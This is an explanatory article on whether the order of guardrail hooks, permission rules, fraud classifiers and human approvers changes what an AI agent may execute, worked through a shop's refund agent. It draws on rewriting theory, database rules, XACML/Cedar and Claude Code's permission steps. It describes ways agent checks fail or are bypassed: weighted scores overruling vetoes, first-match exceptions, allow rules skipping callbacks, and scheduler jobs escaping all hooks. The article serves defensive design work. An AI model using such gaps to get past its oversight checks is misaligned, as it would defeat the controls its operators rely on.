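# Does the order of guardrail hooks and monitors change what an AI agent is permitted to do?

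## What happens between an agent's tool call and its execution

An AI agent combines a language model with software that can act on the world, for example by running a shell command, editing a file, sending a message or paying out money. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with given arguments. The software then either carries out the request or refuses it. Developers place checks between the request and its execution. A check may be a few lines of code, a separate AI model or a person. Several checks may apply to one call, and different teams may have written them, so someone has to put them in order or let them run in parallel.

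The order of the checks doesn't change what the agent may do if three conditions hold: every check is pure (it reads the call and returns an answer without changing the call or any stored data), all the checks evaluate the same final version of the call against the same data, and the pipeline applies the most restrictive answer. Each check then returns the same answer in any order, so the most restrictive answer is also the same. If any of these conditions fails, the order can matter, and in some pipelines one order allows a call that another would have stopped.

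*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) proves that if no check rewrites the action, its context or the evidence behind it, then the combined answer is the same in every order, running a check twice changes nothing, and adding a check never makes the outcome more permissive. An exhaustive computer test of a model with five possible answers found no exception in 17,151 tests. The proof assumes that a check always returns the same answer for the same input. A check that runs on a language model may not, so two runs of the same pipeline can disagree for reasons unrelated to order.

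### The refund agent and its checks

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The refund tool needs an order number, an amount and a currency. Four things stand between the agent and the payment: a hook that converts foreign currencies into dollars, a permission rule that enforces the shop's $100 cap on each refund, a classifier model that looks for fraud, and a human approver. This set-up is ordinary. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a refund tool as an example in its instructions for developers, with a rule that permits only refunds below 1,000.

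A hook is code that the agent software runs at a fixed point. *SemaClaw* (2026), a description of one agent system, defines it as a callback on a named event, such as the start of a task, a tool call (before or after it runs), a permission request or an error. The important hook for permissions is the one that runs before the tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists such hooks in several widely used agent frameworks. Their names differ, but they all keep the tool from running until a decision comes back. Because the hook is in the software and not in the model's text, an attacker who tricks the model into requesting a harmful call must still get past the check.

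In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can be a script, a web request, a prompt to a model or a second agent, and it can replace the tool's arguments before the tool runs. The shop's currency converter is a rewriting hook because it replaces arguments in this way. The shop's other checks only return a verdict of allow, ask a human, or deny.

A permission rule attaches one of those verdicts to a condition that software can test, such as "amount above 100: deny". The rule limits what the software will run, whereas a prompt instruction never to refund more than $100 affects what the model tries to do. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction. Rules can also depend on information outside the call, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* gives examples that use the caller's identity, the time of day, a classifier's score, or events earlier in the session.

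The shop can't write "looks like fraud" as a simple condition, so it uses a classifier model, which reads the call and some context and estimates whether the call is acceptable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) measures the two kinds of error such a model can make: the miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that the checker approves, and the false-block rate is the share of authorized actions that it blocks. A "monitor" is any check that watches an agent's actions and can object to them, so the term covers both the classifier and the permission rule.

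A tool call that needs human approval pauses the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the usual mechanism, in which the software records an interruption instead of executing the tool, gives the application a saved state, and resumes the same run from that state once someone has approved or rejected the call. The decision may take seconds or much longer. Human reviewers are fallible, though. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time and clicking through prompts that looked familiar.

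Finally, the audit log lets someone reconstruct these steps afterwards. A minimal log lists the tool calls, and a useful one adds each check's verdict, the final decision and what happened when the tool ran, since an approved call, such as a payment, can still fail.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer sends back a lamp, and the agent requests a refund of $80. The agent software receives the call and first runs the currency hook. The amount is already in dollars, so the hook leaves the call unchanged. The permission rule compares 80 with 100 and returns "allow". The classifier reads the customer's history, finds that this is the third return this month, and returns "ask".

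The software now has two different verdicts on one call. The shop combines them with a deny-wins policy, under which the most restrictive verdict applies. Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow, so the result here is ask. The call goes to the human approver, who looks at the returns, finds them plausible and approves. The payment tool runs, and the log records the rule's allow, the classifier's ask, the human's approval and the payment reference.

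The permission rule would have blocked a refund of $180, whatever the human approver thought of the customer. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes the same restriction in its design, so no later approval can make an action executable once the authorization check has blocked it. The approver in the shop decides cases that the other checks have left open and cannot overrule a denial.

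Products divide the path of a tool call differently, but the same elements recur: a proposed call, checks that may change or judge it, a way of combining their verdicts, execution, and a record. In Claude Code, for instance, a call goes through hooks, deny rules, ask rules, a permission mode, allow rules, and a final callback to the application.

### Four meanings of "order"

People who argue about the order of guardrails often mean different things by "order". A team may mean the order in which a configuration file lists its checks, while the bug it is investigating comes from which check returned a result first.

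The configured order is the sequence that a developer has written down. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test bed for attacks on AI agents that operate a simulated control room, has ten optional guardrails, and messages pass through the enabled ones in a fixed sequence. One guardrail forbids the suppression of certain alarms. It comes after an AI advisor that can veto actions, so that overriding the advisor's veto still does not authorize a forbidden suppression. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, hooks approve, reject or modify a call. The first rejection ends the process, so the configured order also determines which checks run.

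The start order is the sequence in which checks begin work. It can differ from the configured order because many systems launch checks together. OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts all matching command hooks concurrently, and OpenAI's *Hooks* states that one hook cannot prevent another from starting. Moving a strict hook to the top of the list therefore doesn't keep the others from running. Claude Code also runs matching hooks in parallel, but if more than twelve of them use a model, it runs twelve at once and starts the rest as those finish. Some checks may therefore begin after others have returned results.

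The finish order is the sequence in which verdicts arrive. A rule that compares two numbers answers almost at once, a classifier takes longer, and a person may not respond for some time. If the software waits for every verdict and then applies a deny-wins rule, the finish order doesn't affect the result, but some software doesn't wait. When Claude Code passes a permission request to an outside application, its permission hooks run alongside that application, and Anthropic says "whichever decides first applies". A slow network can therefore make two runs with identical settings end differently.

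The action order is the sequence of the agent's own tool calls, which is separate from the order of the checks. The shop's $100 limit applies to each refund separately, so it treats a refund the same way whether it comes first or fifth. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also supports rules that depend on earlier calls, such as requiring an approval earlier in the session before a transfer or keeping a running total under a budget. Under these rules, the same two calls can get different verdicts in the opposite order, even if the checks always run in the same sequence. Besanson leaves action order out of the analysis, which covers one action at a time given the state at that moment.

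Anyone who claims that a pipeline is "order-independent" therefore needs to specify which order they mean. A test that shuffles the configuration file varies the configured order but may not vary the others.

### The same verdict and a safe action

A pipeline can return the same verdict whatever order its checks run in and still permit refunds that the shop should not issue. It can also return the right verdicts in its current order but different ones if the checks are reordered.

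An unsafe permit is a tool call that runs even though, in the form and at the moment it runs, it breaks a rule the pipeline exists to enforce. Besanson defines a closely related property, per-action soundness, which requires the action that executes to satisfy every check at the time of execution, on the data in force then. An action can be sound in this sense and still wrong if it has a defect that no check can recognise. Combining checks detects only what at least one of them can detect alone. In Besanson's experiments, which combined three existing control systems, two kinds of false but plausible values went undetected by each system alone and by all three together.

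So judging safety requires a standard from outside the pipeline. For each test task, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* defines what the agent may modify, then labels every action by whether it stays within those limits, regardless of what the checker decided.

An order-independent pipeline can let dangerous calls through for the plain reason that its checks miss them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among the routine permission prompts. The testers refused it in 143 cases. Anthropic's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, and in only 6 did a tester refuse something that the classifier had allowed. Put the testers and the classifier behind a deny-wins rule, assume that each would have answered as before,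 and together they stop 943 commands. The other 110 go through whether the person or the classifier comes first. (The numbers come from the company that sells the classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. The arithmetic about order does not depend on that.)

A call can also bypass the checks. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can affect a computer system. By the paper's analysis, five of them escape every arrangement of controls considered except one inside the operating-system kernel. One of the five is handing a job to a scheduler that runs it later, outside the agent software. If the shop's agent could do that, a scheduled script might pay refunds without being checked against the $100 rule, and rearranging the hooks would not help. Most of the analysis rests on reasoning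 about designs, because the test workload exercised only four of the fifteen paths, and the scheduler was not among them.

Conversely, a pipeline can be safe but depend on order, which is less alarming and easy to overlook. Suppose the shop drops its deny-wins rule and stops at the first check that returns anything other than allow. It also adds a rule that sends every new customer's refund to a human. A new customer makes an honest claim for $60, and the classifier wrongly flags it as fraud. If the classifier runs first, the shop refuses the refund, but if the new-customer rule runs first, the call goes to the approver, who grants it, and the classifier never runs. The order changes the verdict, but neither outcome is an unsafe permit, because the refund was legitimate and below the limit. The difference still matters to the customer who is refused the $60, and it may matter to an auditor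 who finds two identical claims with opposite outcomes.

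## When two checks can swap places: commuting steps and confluence

Repeatedly swapping neighbouring checks can turn any order into any other, so the basic question is when two neighbours can swap without changing the result. We can model the pipeline as acting on a state with three parts: the call as it currently stands, the data the shop has stored, and the verdict so far. Each check or hook is a function from one state to the next. The currency converter changes the call, a hook that counts refunds changes the stored data, and the $100 rule reads the call and changes only the verdict.

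Programming-language theory uses the same device. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) models a computer's memory as a function from names to integers, and a running program as a sequence of statements that change that memory. In the small language that opens the text, at most one rule applies in any state, so a program can have only one outcome. A set of hooks that could run in several orders is not guaranteed to have only one.

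Two steps f and g commute if running them in either order gives the same state, so that g(f(s)) = f(g(s)) for every state s that the pipeline can reach. All three parts of the state have to match, so two hooks do not commute if swapping them leaves the verdict the same but changes the refund amount.

### What each step reads and writes

Nobody can try every possible state, but you can often tell whether two steps can swap places by listing what each one reads and writes. The computer scientist Arthur Bernstein published the standard test in 1966 as a way to decide which parts of a program can run in parallel. Two steps meet Bernstein's conditions if neither writes anything the other reads and they never write to the same place.

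Steps that meet the conditions always commute. Neither f nor g changes anything the other reads, so each calculates the same values in either order. They write to different places, so neither overwrites the other's values, and everything else stays as it was. Both orders therefore end in the same state.

Suppose the shop has a hook that puts order numbers into a standard format. This formatter and the currency converter pass the test, because the formatter uses only the order number and the converter uses only the amount and currency. The converter and the $100 rule fail it, because the converter writes the amount that the rule reads.

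Two steps can fail the test and still give the same result in either order. In an example program from Mikulski (2023), one statement adds 3 to y and another adds z to y. Statements that share a variable count as dependent, so these two fail the test, but y ends up with the same value whichever runs first.

Two pure checks under a deny-wins rule also fail Bernstein's test, because both write to the verdict, even though their order makes no difference. A developer can make them pass by having each check write its answer to its own slot and combining the answers at the end.

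The test is reliable only if the lists are complete. A hook may be a script that reads a file, the clock or an outside service, and a developer who leaves one of these off the list can wrongly conclude that two hooks are independent.

### From pairs to every order

A pipeline with n steps has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 24 for four steps and 3,628,800 for ten. If every pair of steps commutes, all of these orders give the same result, so for ten steps it is enough to check 45 pairs.

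The proof turns one order into another by swapping neighbouring steps. The step that should come first moves forward one place at a time until it is first, then the step that should come second moves up in the same way, and so on. For example, ABC becomes CBA by way of ACB and CAB. No swap changes the final state. The steps before the swapped pair are unchanged, so the pair starts from the same state. Because the two steps commute, the pair also ends in the same state, and so do all the steps after it.

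The swapped pair may be in the middle of the pipeline, so it has to commute in the states that arise there as well as on the agent's original call. Suppose the shop adds a fee hook, which deducts a $10 restocking fee once per refund, and a clip hook, which lowers any amount above $100 to $100. On a $60 refund, both orders give $50. But if an earlier hook adds $48 for return shipping, the pair starts from $108. Deducting the fee first gives $98, which the clip hook doesn't change, while clipping first gives $100 and then $90 after the fee. A developer who tested the two hooks only on the original $60 would miss this difference.

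For an amount of x dollars, clipping to $100 before deducting the $10 fee gives min(x, 100) − 10, and deducting the fee first gives min(x − 10, 100). The results are equal if x is 100 or less. Above 100, deducting the fee first gives the larger result, by x − 100 dollars until x reaches 110 and by $10 from then on.

Disagreement between the two orders does no harm if it occurs only in states that can never arise. If an earlier rule stops every refund above $100, the fee hook and the clip commute on every refund that gets past it, although the clip then changes nothing. But developers should be slow to rule states out, because a language model writes the call's arguments and an attacker may be able to influence the model. It is safer to assume that any value the tool accepts will eventually occur.

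### Orders that count as one

Most pipelines mix pairs of steps that commute with pairs that don't. Mazurkiewicz's *Introduction to Trace Theory* describes a 1977 theory for this situation. It begins with a list of which steps depend on each other. Two orders are equivalent if one can become the other through swaps of neighbouring independent steps, and a trace is a full set of equivalent orders. In one example, a depends on both b and c, while b and c are independent. The sequence abbca then shares a trace with only two other sequences, abcba and acbba, because the c can move past either b but not past an a.

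If every pair is independent, a single trace contains all n! orders, which is the earlier result about commuting pairs. But the shop's currency converter, $100 rule and order-number formatter have six possible orders and two traces. The converter runs before the rule in one trace and after it in the other, and the formatter can go anywhere. A tester needs to run only one order from each trace.

Orders in the same trace always give the same result. Orders in different traces may also agree, because the list of dependencies usually includes any two steps whose order might matter, even if it turns out not to. In Mikulski's program, the sequences acbd and acdb belong to different traces because b and d share the variable y, but they leave the same numbers in memory.

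Mazurkiewicz developed the theory partly because he was dissatisfied with the usual way of describing concurrent systems at the time, which was to list every possible sequence of actions. Such a list doesn't distinguish a real choice between mutually exclusive actions from a lack of information about which of two unrelated actions came first. A database that serves many users has to make this distinction so that it can run unrelated transactions together and keep conflicting ones in order. An engineer who compares two runs of a guardrail pipeline has a similar problem. If the outcomes differ, moving the formatter from first to last can't be the reason, but swapping the converter and the rule might be.

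### Running the hooks again

Hooks that don't commute may still reach the same result if the software runs them repeatedly until nothing changes. Suppose one euro is worth $1.20 and the agent requests a refund of 90 euros. The clip hook lowers any number above 100 to 100, regardless of currency. If the converter runs first, it turns 90 euros into $108, and the clip lowers this to $100. If the clip runs first, it leaves 90 unchanged, and the converter then produces $108, which is above the shop's limit. A second pass fixes this because the clip lowers 108 to 100. Repeated passes don't make the fee hook and the clip reach the same result in both orders.

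| Starting amount | Order | After one pass | After rerunning until nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 euros | convert, clip | $100 | $100 |
| 90 euros | clip, convert | $108 | $100 |
| $108 | fee, clip | $98 | $98 |
| $108 | clip, fee | $90 | $90 |

In the euro case, the clip first runs when there is nothing for it to change, so running it once more is enough. The method also works when both hooks would change the original refund. If the converter runs first, a refund of 150 euros becomes $180 and then $100. If the clip runs first, the refund becomes 100 euros, then $120, then $100 when the clip runs again.

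The fee case is different because the first pass destroys information. Once the fee hook has made its one deduction and the amount is no more than $100, neither hook will change it again, so $98 and $90 are both final. Which is right depends on whether the shop means its limit to apply to the customer's claim or to the payment after fees, and the code doesn't specify that. Both amounts are within the limit, so neither order produces an unsafe permit, but one pays the customer $8 less. Besanson, who found two working hooks that do not commute, treats the order of such hooks as part of the policy, to be written down and kept under version control.

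Rerunning also requires hooks that can detect changes they have already made. The fee hook has to record in the shop's stored data that it has charged the fee. Without that record, it would deduct another $10 on every pass, and the amount would go from $98 to $88 to $78 without ever settling.

### Termination and confluence

Rewriting theory, which studies objects that change step by step under fixed rules, has exact terms for these differences. Here a rule "applies" to a state if it would change that state. The definitions below follow *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting* (2026).

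- A normal form is a state to which no rule applies, so the process stops there.
- A system is terminating if no sequence of steps goes on forever.
- A system is locally confluent if, whenever two different steps are possible from one state, the two resulting states can each continue to some common state.
- A system is confluent if the same is true after any number of steps on each side.

Ohlebusch explains in *Advanced Topics in Term Rewriting* that termination means every computation produces a result, and confluence means there is only one. The converter and the clip have both properties, so every refund has a single final amount whichever hook runs first. The fee hook and the clip terminate but are not even locally confluent. From $108, the fee hook leads to $98, which is final, and the clip leads to $100, which can only continue to $90, so the two branches never reach the same amount.

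Confluence is a weaker condition than commuting. If two hooks commute, running each once gives the same state in either order, so the two branches meet after one more step each. Confluent hooks may need several more steps, as the converter and the clip do. A pipeline that runs each hook exactly once doesn't benefit from confluence, because it may stop before the branches meet.

Checking confluence directly would mean comparing branches of every length. Newman's lemma, which Max Newman proved in 1942, states that a terminating system is confluent if and only if it is locally confluent, so only single steps need comparing in such a system.

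To prove the lemma, call a state ambiguous if it can end in two different normal forms, and suppose such a state exists. Take two runs from it that end differently. If both begin with the same step, the state after that step is also ambiguous. If they begin with different steps, local confluence means that the states they lead to can both reach a common state, which in turn leads to some normal form. If neither of those two states were ambiguous, both runs would have to end in that normal form, but they end differently. So every ambiguous state has another ambiguous state one step away. This would allow an endless sequence of steps, which is impossible in a terminating system, so no state is ambiguous.

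The lemma fails without termination, and four badly configured hooks give a counterexample. One converts euros to dollars, and another converts dollars to euros. A third sends any euro refund to a European bank and locks the call against further changes. A fourth sends any dollar refund to an American bank and locks the call in the same way.

When a refund is at 90 euros, one hook can convert it to $108 and another can lock it at the European bank. These branches can meet, because a third hook can convert the $108 back to 90 euros, which the European-bank hook can then lock. The two steps from $108 can meet in the same way, so the system is locally confluent. Yet one run can end with 90 euros locked at the European bank and another with $108 locked at the American bank, and neither can change after that. Both unlocked states are ambiguous because each can lead to either result, and the refund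 can move back and forth between them forever.

So a developer can first show that rerunning the hooks always stops, then examine each case in which two hooks could act on the same state. Stopping is easy to show for the converter and the clip. The converter changes a refund from euros at most once, and the clip can lower the amount at most once before that and once after, so no refund changes more than three times.

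Some systems are confluent even if they never stop. Ohlebusch proves this for rules that replace one pattern in an expression with another, provided that no two patterns overlap and no pattern uses the same variable twice. As with Bernstein's conditions, the rules cannot interfere with each other because they work on separate parts.

No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary set of rules is confluent, and requiring the rules to always terminate isn't enough to make confluence decidable. *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting* concerns rules that rewrite a ring of symbols and always make it shorter. Such rules must eventually stop because the ring can't shrink forever, but whether they are confluent is still undecidable. Besanson leaves the general question open for hooks and points out that with three or more hooks, running one can create new work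 for an earlier one.

### Three questions about database rules

Database researchers ran into these problems decades before AI agents existed. Widom, Cochrane and Lindsay, in *Implementing Set-Oriented Production Rules as an Extension to Starburst*, describe rules that a database runs automatically when certain events occur or conditions hold. (Starburst was an IBM Almaden research centre database system.) For example, a new sale might trigger a rule that orders more stock if fewer than ten items are left. The rule's action changes the database, which may trigger further rules, and several rules may be waiting to run at once.

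*Behavior Of Database Production Rules* (Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein, 1992) gave methods for analysing, before a set of rules is run, whether the rules always stop, always leave the database in the same final state, and always produce the same visible actions in the same order. The last property is called observable determinism. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes Aiken and colleagues, who wrote in 1995 that rule processing "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer".

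The termination analysis uses a graph with an arrow from one rule to another wherever the first can trigger the second. If the graph has no loop, the rules must stop. The same method works for hooks. Converting an amount can make clipping necessary, but clipping never makes conversion necessary, so the graph for those two hooks has no loop. The graph does have a loop when one hook converts euros to dollars and another converts dollars to euros. A loop means the rules might run forever, but it doesn't prove they will, because their conditions may break the cycle in practice.

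The confluence check relies on pairs of rules that commute. In *Declarative Semantics for Active Rules*, two rules commute if, for every database, running them in either order produces the same database. The simplest method tests every pair, but Aiken and colleagues reduced the work by looking for the smallest sets of rules that have to commute. If a developer has given one rule priority over another, their order is fixed and the pair needs no test of its own. If neither rule has priority, testing only those two is not enough, because the first may trigger a third rule that takes priority over the second. The analysis therefore collects the rules that could run in between on each side, and every rule on one side must commute with every rule on the other.

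Observable determinism needs separate treatment from confluence because a rule set can have either one without the other. Suppose one rule texts the customer about a refund and another alerts the fraud team, and neither changes any stored data. The database ends up the same in either order, but the messages go out in a different sequence, so the rules are confluent without being observably deterministic. The reverse happens when two rules write different values into a field that nobody outside the database ever sees. The final value depends on which rule ran last, but neither rule takes a visible action. Similarly, showing that a guardrail pipeline always reaches the same verdict does not show that it always sends its alerts in the same order.

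When the analysis cannot guarantee one of the three properties, it identifies the rules responsible. One remedy is to put all the rules in a fixed order of priority, which guarantees confluence, as *Declarative Semantics for Active Rules* notes. The result can still be wrong. For example, a shop that always runs the clip once and then the converter once will turn a refund of 90 euros into $108 every time.

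Static analysis of this kind is conservative, so it can reject rules that would behave well. Baralis and Widom (2000), in *An algebraic approach to static analysis of active database rules*, developed a less conservative method that uses the algebra of database queries to determine when one rule's action can affect another. Suppose one rule updates French orders and another reads Japanese ones. A test that only lists tables would report a conflict because both rules use the orders table, but analyzing the rules' conditions can show that no order belongs to both groups.

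This precision depends on rules written in a language that a program can analyse. Some guardrails meet this condition, such as a permission rule that compares an amount with 100. But a hook may instead be a script in any programming language or a prompt to a model, and then the analysis has to rely mostly on the developer's declaration of what the hook reads and writes. Software can enforce that declaration by passing the hook only the fields it lists and discarding any other changes the hook makes to the call. If the hook can also reach files or outside services, the software has to restrict those too. Otherwise, the declaration may satisfy Bernstein's conditions even though the hook's actual reads and writes violate them.

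## Combining allow, ask and deny verdicts

Pure checks can't rewrite an amount twice or loop forever, so the remaining issue is how the software combines their verdicts. Only some methods give the same result in every order, and even one that does can let one check's approval cancel another's refusal.

### The most restrictive verdict

The deny-wins rule ranks verdicts as allow < ask < deny, and the combined verdict is the highest one that any check returned.

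The maximum has three properties that together make the order of the checks irrelevant:

- It is commutative: max(a, b) = max(b, a), so two verdicts can swap places.
- It is associative: max(max(a, b), c) = max(a, max(b, c)), so it doesn't matter which verdicts the software combines first.
- It is idempotent: max(a, a) = a, so a repeated verdict counts once.

Because of the first two properties, neither order nor grouping changes the combined verdict. The shop could combine three fraud checks into one verdict, combine that with the payment team's verdict, and get the same result as if all the checks were in one list. Idempotence means that repeating a verdict doesn't change the result. This matters because duplicate hooks easily arise when settings come from several files. Claude Code runs a hook once if several settings files define it, but Anthropic notes that a plugin's copy of the same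 hook stays separate. If the hook is a pure check, the second copy takes some time to run but can't change the verdict.

Besanson's proof of order-independence (Proposition 2) relies on these properties. The five possible answers, from least to most restrictive, are admit, substitute, degrade, escalate and block. The proof covers any number of checks. The computer test covered only the 780 possible sequences of one to four answers, but it adds some assurance about the software because it ran the program's own combining function.

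One part of the proposition, that an added check never makes the outcome more permissive, can easily fail in practice. It holds if "allow" means only "no objection" and a call without objections runs. In Claude Code, "allow" means more than that. If a hook finishes without output, the call goes on to the usual permission steps, which may end in a prompt to the user. Anthropic explains that a hook that returns "allow" skips that prompt, although deny and ask rules still apply. Adding such a hook to a set of hooks that return nothing can therefore turn a prompt into automatic execution, regardless of the order of the hooks.

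### When the first matching rule decides

Many rule lists, including those of most firewalls, work differently. The software reads the list from the top, and the first rule that applies to the call decides. Suppose the shop has two rules:

- Allow refunds to premium customers.
- Deny refunds above $100.

Suppose a premium customer asks for a $150 refund, so both the premium-customer rule and the $100 cap apply. The shop pays if the rules are in the order shown and refuses if they are swapped. If the cap is meant to bind everyone, the order shown produces an unsafe permit. If premium customers are meant to be exempt, swapping the rules blocks a legitimate refund. Neither rule mentions the other, so only their order records what the shop intended.

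First-match combining is associative and idempotent but not commutative, so moving a rule can change the outcome. Repeating a rule further down the list has no effect, because the first copy has already matched every call that the second would match.

Swapping two neighbouring rules in such a list doesn't change the outcome if they return the same verdict, if no call matches both, or if earlier rules already catch every call that matches both. A developer can therefore search for overlapping rules with different verdicts instead of testing every order. The shop's two rules both match premium refunds above $100 but return different verdicts, so their order matters only for those refunds.

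People use first-match lists because they make it easy to write an exception by putting a narrow allow rule above a broad deny rule. Under deny-wins, adding an allow rule can't create an exception, so the shop would have to rewrite the deny rule as "deny refunds above $100 unless the customer is premium". Claude Code's permission rules have this restriction. In an example from Anthropic, a rule that denies every `aws` command also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule names exactly that command. This is less convenient, but nobody can override a deny rule by inserting an allow rule at the top of a file.

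Order does matter for one feature of Claude Code's deny lists. A pattern that starts with an exclamation mark exempts files from the rules listed before it. If a list denies reading `*.env` and then has `!sample.env`, the agent can't read any file ending in .env except those named sample.env. If the exclamation-mark pattern comes first, it has no effect and sample.env stays blocked. The wrong order therefore blocks too much rather than too little, and a user will probably notice. A project's exclamation-mark pattern also can't cancel a rule from the organisation's settings.

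### Combining rules in XACML and Cedar

Access-control engineers faced the same choice long before AI agents. XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), an OASIS standard for writing access policies, lets policy writers choose how to combine rules, and version 3.0 defines several algorithms for doing so. Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's rules for agents, always combines policies the same way. It allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does.

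The table applies these methods to the shop's two rules. The last column is for a $60 refund to an ordinary customer, which neither rule covers.

| Combining method | $150 premium refund, allow rule first | $150 premium refund, deny rule first | $60 ordinary refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML deny-overrides | deny | deny | not applicable |
| XACML permit-overrides | allow | allow | not applicable |
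| XACML first-applicable | allow | deny | not applicable |
| XACML only-one-applicable | indeterminate | indeterminate | not applicable |
| XACML permit-unless-deny | deny | deny | allow |
| XACML deny-unless-permit | allow | allow | deny |
| Cedar | deny | deny | deny |

Only first-applicable depends on the order of the rules. Only-one-applicable avoids this dependence by treating any overlap as an error. It works on whole policies, so each of the shop's rules would need its own policy. This is reasonable for a shop whose policies are supposed to cover separate cases, because an overlap then means somebody has made a mistake.

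The last column matters as much as the others because agents often make calls that no rule covers. A "not applicable" verdict leaves the decision to the application, and an application that treats this verdict as permission will run any call the policy doesn't cover. Cedar denies such calls by default.

XACML also has "ordered" versions of deny-overrides and permit-overrides, which return the same decisions but evaluate the rules in the listed order. The order matters because a rule can attach an obligation to its verdict, such as writing to a log or notifying someone. With plain deny-overrides, the software may evaluate the rules in any order and stop at the first deny, so two runs can both refuse a refund but notify different people. OASIS warns that this makes the set of obligations non-deterministic.

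OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) is a draft successor to XACML that applies its model to formats other than XML. It keeps deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable among its standard algorithms and lets users define their own. Neither XACML nor Cedar has an "ask" verdict. A team that uses one of them for its agent can treat a human's approval as a fact about the request and write a rule that checks for it, but the human must then approve before the final evaluation.

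### Methods that ignore order and overrule a denial

Permit-overrides takes the minimum of the verdicts, which is commutative, associative and idempotent, just like the maximum. Suppose the agent requests an $80 refund, and the $100 rule returns allow but the fraud classifier returns deny. Under permit-overrides, the shop pays whichever check runs first. Adding checks makes the agent's limits looser, because each new check is another chance for an allow and can never block a call that would otherwise run. The method works when any one reason is enough to grant permission, such as letting people read a file if they wrote it or if they work in the legal department. It doesn't suit safety checks that are each meant to stop something different.

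Weighted scoring has a subtler version of the same fault. Each check gives the call a score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a veto. The software multiplies each score by that check's weight, adds the results, and allows the call if the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the fraud classifier has weight 0.4, the $100 rule and a delivery-address check have weight 0.3 each, and the threshold is 0.6. The agent requests a $5,000 refund. The $100 rule scores it 0, but the other two checks find nothing wrong and score it 1. The total is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the shop pays out $5,000. If only the classifier had scored it 0, the total would have been exactly 0.6, which is also enough. No single check in this pipeline can stop a call, whatever order the checks run in.

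Let W be the sum of the weights and τ the threshold. If a check with weight w vetoes a call, the others can contribute at most W − w, so the check has a real veto only if τ > W − w. The check with the smallest weight is therefore the easiest to overrule. Besanson shows that some vetoed call can pass if and only if τ is at most W minus the smallest weight, here 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. At a threshold of 0.65 only the classifier has a real veto, while above 0.7 all three checks do. But a threshold above 0.7 also blocks some calls that no check vetoes. For example, a call that scores 0.7 on every check fails at a threshold of 0.75.

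An earlier draft of Besanson's paper claimed that any weighted scoring method could overrule a veto. A reviewer refuted this with an example of three checks, each of weight 1, and a threshold of 2.5, where a vetoed call can score at most 2. Weighted scoring can therefore be safe, but only if a vetoed call can't reach the threshold, and somebody has to check this again whenever a weight or the threshold changes.

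Weighted scoring is also not idempotent, meaning that a duplicate check can change the verdict. With a threshold of 0.75, the $5,000 refund fails with a score of 0.7. If a developer accidentally registers the address check twice, its 0.3 counts twice, the score rises to 1.0, and the refund goes through.

To measure how much a bad setting can let through, Besanson listed all 125 combinations of verdicts from three checks with five possible verdicts each. In 98 of them, at least one check blocks the action or escalates it to a human, so deny-wins would hold the action. Besanson then tried 66 sets of weights with four thresholds, and the worst setting admitted 48 of the 98.

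That figure describes an extreme. Giving one check all the weight, with a threshold of 0.5, produces exactly 48, and such a pipeline ignores its other two checks altogether. The shop's more ordinary weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with a threshold of 0.6 admit 20 of the 98 on the same scale, and 7 of those 20 contain an outright block. (They also hold 3 of the 27 combinations in which no check objects.)

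The number of possible combinations doesn't show how often each one occurs. In Besanson's simulated purchasing decisions, the most permissive setting let through an average of 13,775 actions per run that deny-wins would have held. The paper gives totals for one run, in which deny-wins held 13,793 actions, so nearly all of them could pass under the permissive setting. This may be because more than one check flagged only 634 of those actions. Checks that look for different problems will usually flag an action alone, and a weighted sum overrides a single check most easily. The traffic was artificial, with budgets and caps set to trigger the checks, so these results don't show how common the problem is in real systems.

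Besanson accepts weighted scores for choosing among actions that every check has already cleared. The shop could use deny-wins to rule out forbidden refunds and then use a score to choose between a card refund and store credit.

### Claude Code's permission steps

Claude Code mixes these methods, so where a developer puts a check can decide whether it runs at all. For applications built on Claude Code, Anthropic documents six steps:

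1. Hooks run. A hook can deny the call or pass it on. If it returns allow, the deny and ask rules still apply.
2. A matching deny rule refuses the call, even if a hook allowed it.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call directly to the application's callback in step 6.
4. The permission mode may approve the call. One mode approves file edits in the working directory, and another, called bypassPermissions, approves nearly everything that gets this far.
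5. A matching allow rule approves the call.
6. The callback, a function in the developer's own application, decides whatever is left, often by asking a user.

The first two steps follow deny-wins, meaning a denial in either is enough to block the call, so swapping them wouldn't change the verdict if the checks are pure. From step 4 onwards, the first step that approves the call ends the process, and the later steps don't run.

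Suppose the shop builds its agent this way and writes the $100 limit into the callback. The limit works in testing. Later, somebody adds the refund tool to the allow list to reduce the number of prompts. A $180 refund now matches the allow rule in step 5, so the callback never runs and the refund goes through. The same function installed as a hook would have run in step 1 and denied the refund. Anthropic warns about this and recommends a hook for any check that must cover every call. The TypeScript version of the software also prints a warning when an application's own options would bypass the callback, but it can't detect allow rules from settings files.

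When the hooks in step 1 return different verdicts, the most restrictive one applies. From most to least restrictive, the verdicts are deny, defer, ask and allow. "Defer", an addition to the usual three, pauses the call so that an outside program can collect an answer and resume later. Anthropic limits it to non-interactive runs and to turns with a single tool call. If the agent makes several calls at once, Claude Code ignores the defer and the call continues through the normal steps. A shop that used "defer" to hold large refunds would lose that protection whenever the agent requested two refunds together, unless a later step caught them.

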